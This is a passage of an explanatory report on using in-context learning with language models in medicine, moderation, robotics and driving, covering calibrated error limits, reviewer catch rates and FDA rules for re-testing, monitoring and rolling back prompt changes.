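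Calibration reports must not enter the archive either, since the model could copy their labels during the next calibration. Trying many prompts on one calibration set is a subtler mistake. Suppose the staff try 20 prompts with error rates just above the limit, each with a 5% chance of passing. If the results were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts fixes this, but a claim of "below 2%" then needs 297 queued reports without an error instead of 149.

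Finally, the average error rate can be low even when one group's is high. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that has 90% coverage because it is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. In the worked example, the queue at the 95% threshold might include 60 reports on children, with five of the seven errors among them. The error rate would then be 8.3% for children and 0.3% for everyone else. Calibrating each important group separately addresses this, but each group needs enough labelled reports of its own. Sixty reports on children could not support a claim of "below 2%" even if none of them were errors, so a radiologist should keep checking every report on a child until the hospital has more labelled ones.

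## Trials in hospitals and robots

A decision rule can limit how often a system acts on wrong answers, but the result also depends on the people who review the answers and, for a robot, on the machine that carries them out. Researchers have tried in-context learning on letters to cancer patients, scores for spinal instability, posts about suicide, household robots and traffic near misses. All the trials used past, invented or staged cases, and none measured errors in routine use.

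### One example, copied into patients' letters

A molecular tumour board is a panel of specialists that recommends cancer treatment based on a tumour's genetic changes. Few patients can follow its reports, and writing a plain-language version of each one takes a lot of time. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on writing these versions from real German reports. One prompt contained only instructions, and the other added one expert-written example for each field the model had to fill in.

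Examples brought all eight models' texts significantly closer to versions written by an oncologist, as measured by automatic scores. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best model overall, the median word overlap rose from 0.53 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. But a single oncologist wrote all 47 reference versions, so a higher score partly means that the model imitated one person's style.

Seven oncologists then checked Llama's texts for 25 patients, two oncologists per text, without knowing which prompt had produced it. They found critical errors, those that could harm the patient, in five of the 25 texts written without examples and ten of the 25 written with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and it hardly could have been with 25 patients, because a sign test counts only the patients for whom the two prompts gave different results. Even if all five patients with a critical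 error in the text written without examples also had one in the text written with them, the p-value would be 0.06.

The content of the errors is stronger evidence than their number. In six texts, the oncologists marked 18 critical errors that came from the examples. One patient's board had recommended assessing the patient for a trial aimed at their mutation. The model left this out and recommended olaparib, a drug that appeared in the example but not in the patient's report. A prompt without examples cannot cause this kind of error. In the other main group of critical errors, the model misjudged which findings mattered. These errors occurred with both prompts, but more often with examples.

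Pakull and colleagues say an expert must check every text before a patient receives it. They also suggest having the model first extract the clinical facts for verification and then write the explanation, but they did not test this. A hospital could also have software flag any drug or trial name that appears in both the example and the output but not in the patient's report.

### Scoring rules and invented spine reports

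*In-context learning enables large language models to achieve human-level performance* (Russe, Reisert and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result. The task was to calculate the Spinal Instability Neoplastic Score, which adds up points for six features of a spinal tumour, such as its location and the pain it causes. A total of 0 to 6 means the spine is stable, 7 to 12 potentially unstable, and 13 to 18 unstable, which often requires surgery. Four models from 2024 scored 100 synthetic reports written by a radiologist.

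| | Correct category | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Models, generic prompt | 26–63% | 4–15% |
| Models, refined prompt | 96–98% | 86–95% |
| Four specialists (median) | 98.5% | 92% |

The generic prompt didn't explain how to calculate the score. With this prompt, all four models did worse than always answering "potentially unstable", which would have been right for 67% of the reports. They often reacted to alarming words such as "collapse" and ignored qualifiers such as "alignment intact".

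The refined prompt listed the points for each feature and had the model explain each part of the score before adding up the total. It contained no labelled reports, so the study is evidence for written rules and step-by-step reasoning, not for examples. It doesn't contradict the tumour board study, because the spine models had no example patient to copy from and chose from fixed categories instead of writing free text.

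The synthetic reports made the task easier. The researchers made sure that each one contained all the information needed for the score, whereas real reports omit or only imply information, contain mistakes and vary in style between hospitals, as Russe and colleagues acknowledge. A model that scores complete reports perfectly might still guess when a report doesn't mention the spine's alignment, and the study could not detect this. The pulmonary embolism study used real reports, and its results were much less clear-cut.

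Only nine of the 100 reports described an unstable spine, so a model with 97% accuracy could have missed three of the nine. Russe and colleagues did not test a rule for acting on the scores. They propose using the model, once it has been validated on large sets of real reports, to calculate scores from radiologists' reports or as a second reader.

### Posts about suicide

In *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, Park, Baik and colleagues (2026) tested models on Korean online posts. Medical experts sorted 452 posts into five categories: illegal (encouraging or assisting suicide), harmful, potentially harmful, harmless, and unrelated to suicide. They also picked ten posts per category as examples.

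The wording of the instructions made a large difference to GPT-3.5, which received no examples in this test:

| Instructions | Illegal posts found | Illegal or harmful posts found |
|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 27% | 66% |
| Names and short descriptions | 20% | 58% |
| Full descriptions, with subcategories | 59% | 87% |

The short descriptions did worse than the names alone, so a hospital should test an incomplete protocol before assuming it is better than no protocol.

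Adding up to five examples per category helped GPT-3.5 find more of the illegal posts. For GPT-4, the strongest model tested, five examples per category barely changed the average F1 on the Korean posts (from 0.574 to 0.581). On a machine-translated English version, they raised it from 0.464 to 0.526, which didn't make up for the loss from translation. Without examples, GPT-4 found 62% of the illegal posts in Korean but only 32% in English, partly because the translation garbled slang and replaced drug names with general terms.

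Under the proposed rule, a moderator reviews every post that the model puts in one of the first three categories and decides whether to report it. Nobody reviews the rest. GPT-3.5 with full instructions failed to mark about 15 of the 111 illegal or harmful posts as such. It may have marked some of these "potentially harmful", in which case they would still reach the moderator, but the others would not. Roberts's rule for referral letters has the same weakness and a similar remedy. People should regularly check a random sample of the posts that the model lets through.

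The real miss rate could be higher than these figures. The team used GPT models to preselect posts for labelling, so the test may underrepresent harmful posts that such models overlook. The team left building and testing the moderation system to future work, so there are no results for model and moderator together.

### Robots that ask for help

Robot researchers have tested the combination of model and human more directly. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a planner called KnowNo around PaLM 2, a Google language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter:

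1. The model receives the instruction, a list of the objects and a few examples from other scenes. It proposes four possible actions, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Software keeps the options above a threshold, which conformal prediction sets using 400 labelled scenarios.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

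A single wrong step can spoil a task with several steps, so these tasks need a lower confidence threshold, which keeps more options at each step. Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration task by the model's lowest confidence in the correct action at any step. This makes the guarantee cover the whole sequence.

The trials ran the planner on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. In the table, a plan counts as successful if the robot chose the right actions, and a task counts as successful if the robot also carried them out.

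| | Kitchen | Sorting food |
|---|---|---|
| Target for plans | 85% | 75% |
| Successful plans, without help → with help | 62% → 87% | 41% → 76% |
| Successful tasks, without help → with help | 51% → 76% | 38% → 74% |
| How often the robot asked | 67% of tasks | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |

Asking for help greatly increased success, and both robots met their targets for plans. The guarantee assumes that a robot can carry out the plans it chooses, but the kitchen robot failed to carry out about one in eight of its correct plans, so it completed only 76% of its tasks.

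The robot asked for help in 92% of its tasks, so it could hardly be left unsupervised. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in a test without the physical robot, the planner still met the 85% target, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person in the kitchen answered 5% of the requests incorrectly, plan success could fall from 87% to about 84%, which is below the target.

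### Later robot planners

Training a model with the threshold in mind can reduce how often it asks for help. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to plan moves in a simulated grid of objects. Their training rewards the correct action and penalises wrong actions that would also stay above the threshold. At a 95% target, the planner asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% without fine-tuning. It completed half of its missions without asking for help, compared with 41% after ordinary fine-tuning.

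Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the special penalty added three percentage points. Fine-tuning also removes the main convenience of in-context learning, since a new set of tasks may require more training. In 80 missions with unfamiliar objects on a smaller grid, the planner produced correct plans 98% of the time and asked for help at only 6% of steps. These results are encouraging, but the smaller grid may have been easier.

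Another problem is that a robot may understand an instruction but be unable to carry it out. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that SayCan, a planner from before KnowNo, already took into account whether an action was likely to succeed physically. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, combine this idea with conformal prediction. Their system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A model that handles text and images then gives a probability to each outcome and to "none of the above". There are three possible responses:

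- If one movement remains above the threshold, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks what the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls, and later learns from the correction.

The team tested the system on a real robot arm that placed a cup in one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes. When instructions were ambiguous, asking questions raised the success rate 15 percentage points above that of a similar system without calibration. Each task had only 20 such trials, so this is a difference of three trials.

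In the cup task, a person had to control the arm for 6% of the time steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched constantly and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several trained versions of its control software disagreed. These figures understate the work of answering questions, because each question counts as only one time step. Learning from corrections changes the robot's behaviour, so the team recalibrates the threshold afterwards.

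### Near misses on the road

In *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making*, Gan, Dao and Zettsu (2025) tested whether language models choose the same evasive manoeuvre, such as braking hard while steering left, as the human driver did in real near misses. They used written descriptions of 1,000 dashcam videos, with 900 as an archive of examples and 100 as test cases.

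The five models tended to be less accurate with one randomly chosen example than with no examples. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. Examples of similar events helped, raising Gemma 2's accuracy to 94%. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, whose accuracy fell as the number of examples grew, however the team chose them. As in the tumour board study, a correct example can mislead a model if it is about a different case.

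These results don't show that a car could rely on the models. The researchers checked every description by hand, whereas a car would have to produce its own from the video within a fraction of a second. They also counted an answer as right only if it matched what the driver had done, although another manoeuvre might have been just as safe. They propose passing the model's choice to the vehicle's control system or to a human driver, but specify no confidence threshold or fallback for doubtful cases. A system that cannot defer to a person would need such a fallback, and even automatic braking can be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.

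### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The proposed uses in medicine and moderation depend on a person noticing the model's mistakes, but none of these studies measured how often people notice them. Pakull and colleagues warn that reviewers tend to trust computer-generated text too much and do worse under time pressure, while Ren and colleagues assume the person is right.

The tumour board study contains some indirect evidence, because two oncologists independently looked for errors in every text. They marked errors in 230 of 1,420 paragraph ratings, and their agreement score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. If the 1,420 ratings cover 710 paragraphs, each rated twice, these figures imply that both oncologists marked an error in about 43 paragraphs and only one did in about 145, so when one marked a paragraph, the other also did only about 37% of the time.

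The study reports almost perfect agreement on critical errors, with a score of 0.94. But this score also counts agreement on the many paragraphs in which neither oncologist found a critical error. The two main groups of critical errors total 42 annotations, and by the same rough calculation, two oncologists who never marked the same paragraph would also score about 0.94.

Two experts can reasonably differ on whether a sentence is wrong or how dangerous it is, so not every disagreement is a missed error. Still, these oncologists had been trained to spot errors, had the original report beside the text and were asked to find mistakes. A busy doctor approving a draft would probably find fewer. The examples may also make review harder. When they were added, the most common errors changed from language errors, which a reader can often notice from the text alone, to factual errors, which a reader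 can find only by checking each statement against the original report.

Even good reviewers miss some errors. If 40% of drafts contain a critical error and reviewers catch 90% of those drafts, 4% of patients still receive a dangerous letter. If 20% of drafts contain a critical error, 2% of patients do. A hospital therefore needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate as well as the model's error rate.

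It can do this by planting known errors in drafts during ordinary work, without telling reviewers which drafts contain them, and removing any that remain before the drafts go out. The errors should resemble the model's own, such as a drug copied from another patient. By the same arithmetic as for the model's error rate, reviewers would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row to support the claim that they miss fewer than 5%.

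Before routine use, the hospital can also run the system on incoming reports without showing anyone its answers, and compare those answers with the radiologists' decisions. This test would include the incomplete and badly worded reports that synthetic tests leave out. It would not show how seeing the model's answers affects radiologists, so the hospital should measure that separately, in a supervised trial where a second radiologist independently reads a sample of the same reports.

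## What regulators and standards require

A system rarely stays the same for long after it does well in a supervised trial. If someone replaces an example, rewrites the protocol or switches to a new version of the model, the trial's results may no longer apply. For medical products, whether someone must retest the changed system is also a legal question. In the United States, the answer depends on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software.

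In the United States, examples in a medical device's prompt are very probably part of the device, so the manufacturer has to re-test when they change. This is an inference, because the FDA's final guidance on changing AI devices doesn't mention prompts or examples, and its 2026 paper that discusses prompts sets no requirements. Europe's AI Act and the rules for aircraft and industrial machinery are separate and may treat examples differently.

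### Three routes for a change

A manufacturer must generally submit a device to the FDA again if a change affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Software that improves every few months would need a constant stream of submissions. Since a law of December 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance, in a *predetermined change control plan*. The current guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe it, it includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the December 2024 text did. In that earlier text, the FDA sets out three routes:

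- If a change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer records it in its quality system (its documented procedures for designing and making the device).
- If a change is significant but the plan covers it, the manufacturer makes it exactly as the plan describes and records it.
- If a change is significant and the plan doesn't cover it, or the manufacturer departs from the planned method, it will probably need a new submission first.

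A departure from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

Adding one example to a prompt or reordering the existing ones can change accuracy a great deal. A manufacturer considering the first route, even for a change as small as swapping one example, therefore cannot know that the edit is insignificant until it has tested the edited prompt.

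### What a plan for changing examples would contain

A plan has three parts. The first describes each change, including how often it will happen, whether software or people will make it, and whether it will be the same at every site. The FDA recommends listing only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. "We may update the prompt" would surely be too vague, but "We will replace up to four examples a quarter with reports on the same kinds of scan, each labelled by two radiologists" has a better chance of being accepted.

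The second part is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. Changing an example involves no retraining, so the manufacturer would presumably explain how it chooses and checks examples instead. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. The combined assessment matters because two replacement examples, each harmless alone, can together leave a prompt with no urgent report.

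The FDA illustrates the rules with six hypothetical devices, none of which uses prompts. The table pairs some of those cases with similar changes to the prompt examples in a product that sorts radiology reports. The pairings are this report's inference, and the first two rows assume that the plan covers the change.

| Change to the prompt or its testing | Similar FDA case | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
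| Better examples, to miss fewer urgent reports | Retraining software to detect more misplaced feeding tubes | Follow the plan |
| Different examples at each hospital | Adapting ventilator software to each site | Follow the plan |
| Testing against a new definition of "urgent" | Testing ventilator software against a different standard from the planned one | New submission |
| Examples of a finding outside the authorised use | Extending feeding tube software to collapsed lungs | New submission |
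| Examples from children, for a product authorised for adults | Using data from patients outside the intended population | New submission |

The feeding tube software is the closest match, because it moves suspicious X-rays up a radiologist's queue. In the FDA's scenario, the manufacturer retrains it to detect collapsed lungs as well, and the change needs a new submission even though the new function is as accurate as the old one. With in-context learning, someone could try to extend the software the same way in an afternoon by pasting in a few examples, so a manufacturer needs a firm rule about who may edit the prompt.

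The FDA doesn't address software that chooses examples separately for each query. A sensible reading is that a fixed archive and a fixed selection method are part of the authorised device, and that adding reports to the archive changes the device. The statistical guarantees for such systems also depend on the archive and selection method staying fixed. If the software adds reports by itself, it resembles what the FDA calls "continuous learning". The agency is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on those changes.

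### Evidence, but no error limit

Test data should be independent of the data used in development, represent the intended patients, and generally come from different sites. For an in-context system, the examples in the prompt and any reports used to choose them should count as development data.

The FDA wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version before it. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update were compared only with the previous version and allowed to be one percentage point worse, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without any of them failing.

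Manufacturers should also consider:

- which high-risk groups and difficult cases need separate tests
- whether a gain in sensitivity (the share of urgent cases found) comes at an unacceptable cost in false alarms
- how to stop developers from learning too much about a test set that they use repeatedly
- whether mistakes in the reference labels tend to coincide with the device's mistakes

The last point matters for an in-context system whenever the same radiologist labels both the examples and the test reports.

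The guidance sets no numerical limit on errors. Each manufacturer proposes specific criteria, and the FDA reviews them. The guidance's hypothetical cases use placeholders such as *x*% and *z*%. In one, a patient monitor must produce fewer false alarms while its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's.

Suppose the margin for the report-sorting product is two percentage points. Out of 1,000 urgent reports, the model finds 950 with the old examples and 945 with the new ones, including 20 it finds only with the old and 15 only with the new. Sensitivity has fallen by 0.5 points, and the 95% interval extends to a fall of about 1.7 points, so the new examples pass. Now suppose the test includes only 130 urgent reports, and the model finds three only with the old examples and two only with the new. The interval then extends to a fall of about 4.1 points, so the new examples fail,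 although they may be just as good as the old ones.

If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. This should stop manufacturers from trying one set of examples after another until one happens to pass.

### Prompts in the 2026 discussion paper

The best official evidence that examples are part of a device comes from a paper on generative AI that the FDA published in August 2026. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the parts of a device that may change over time include the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and the user interface. Examples are part of the prompt, and the software that picks them is a retrieval strategy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative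 AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA as wanting to evaluate the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model (the general model underneath) alone. Replacing a device's six examples with six others changes its configuration.

The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no legal force yet. The agency states that the paper is not draft guidance and doesn't communicate what evidence it will expect. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 were submitted, offering competing advice. The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated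 Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance came several years later.

The paper rates risk on two scales, how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that advises on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high-risk even though it only gives information. A tool that leaves some radiology reports in the ordinary queue would probably rank high too, because a missed haemorrhage can kill. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring.

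Under the proposed approach, the manufacturer would first run laboratory tests and then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Some of the tests Innolitics lists, such as repeating the same query, rewording it and changing the order of the inputs, check for known weaknesses of in-context learning. For an in-context system, shuffling the examples would also make sense. Innolitics counts false confidence as a safety failure. Clinical confirmation could use past cases, live cases with the device's answers hidden, or a prospective trial.

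Here too there is no pass mark. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA does not address how a manufacturer should first derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary. The objection is fair, because a benchmark score of 94% is hard to interpret until someone has decided which mistakes are acceptable in the other 6%.

There is also little precedent for regulated uses of generative AI in medical devices. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics does describe one product cleared in December 2025, but in that product a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the care. Two systems that draft chest X-ray reports have received the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not authorize sale.

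### Who has to re-test

The device's manufacturer is responsible for testing, even if another company built the language model. The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device manufacturers to cite. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and manufacturers would still have to show that their own devices are safe and effective.

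A manufacturer that changes the examples in a prompt can test the new prompt before release, but it may not know when the model's developer changes the model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect changes made by the developer. For changes in general, the FDA is considering options ranging from a note in the quality system to advance authorisation. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate now for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes, which seems prudent whatever the FDA decides.

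The guidance on change plans is about manufacturers and doesn't address a hospital that edits the examples in a product it has bought. The manufacturer may never have tested the resulting configuration. It should therefore either lock the examples or define and test the range of examples that a hospital may supply.

A hospital that builds its own triage prompt from a general model must first determine whether its tool is a medical device. Covington criticises the FDA for leaving this open for generative AI. Existing policy on decision-support software depends partly on whether a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A radiologist who reads every report can do that, but nobody reviews a report that the software leaves in the queue. Whatever its legal position, the hospital has to do the re-testing itself, because nobody else knows when its prompt changes.

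### Monitoring and stopping

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track harm and misdiagnoses after each update, detect a decline in performance for particular groups of patients, and show users which version produced an output. It also asks whether they will have criteria for returning to an earlier version. Each manufacturer answers these questions in its plan, so the guidance contains no general rule such as "stop if the miss rate doubles".

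For an in-context system, "version" must include everything that can change an answer. A useful log would record, for each report, the exact model, the instructions, the examples and their order, the confidence threshold, and the program that reads the model's reply. If software picks the examples, the log also needs the state of the archive. Without this record, staff who discover a missed haemorrhage may be unable to reproduce the prompt that caused it.

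The 2026 paper suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original tests, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift in performance. Innolitics had earlier asked the FDA whether a test repeated every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change to a model. Such a test suits that purpose well because it uses the same reports each time, so any unusual change in the answers points to a change in the system. It cannot detect a change in the incoming reports, however, because that requires new cases with new labels.

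When errors are rare, checking new cases is a slow way to detect problems. Suppose 1% of the reports left in a hospital's queue are urgent, and a new set of examples doubles that share. If radiologists check 100 queued reports a week, they need about nine weeks of results for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the system queues 690 reports a week, about 60 additional urgent patients will have waited by then.

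This delay bears on the most disputed idea in the paper, which is that the FDA, as it is now considering, would accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours the exchange, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version and one population. Lenz doubts that the FDA will agree to it, because the agency has been reluctant to accept similar exchanges for other devices. Monitoring is necessary for a system whose prompt and model keep changing, but for rare and serious errors it is a poor substitute for first testing each new set of examples on enough urgent cases.

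A cautious release would run the new prompt on live reports with its answers hidden, then use it in one department, and then everywhere. Staff should write down beforehand what result will make them go back to the old prompt, and who can order that without a meeting. They also need to check that the old system can be restored, because the old examples will not reproduce it if the developer has withdrawn the model version they were tested with. In that case, the safe fallback is for radiologists to read every report.
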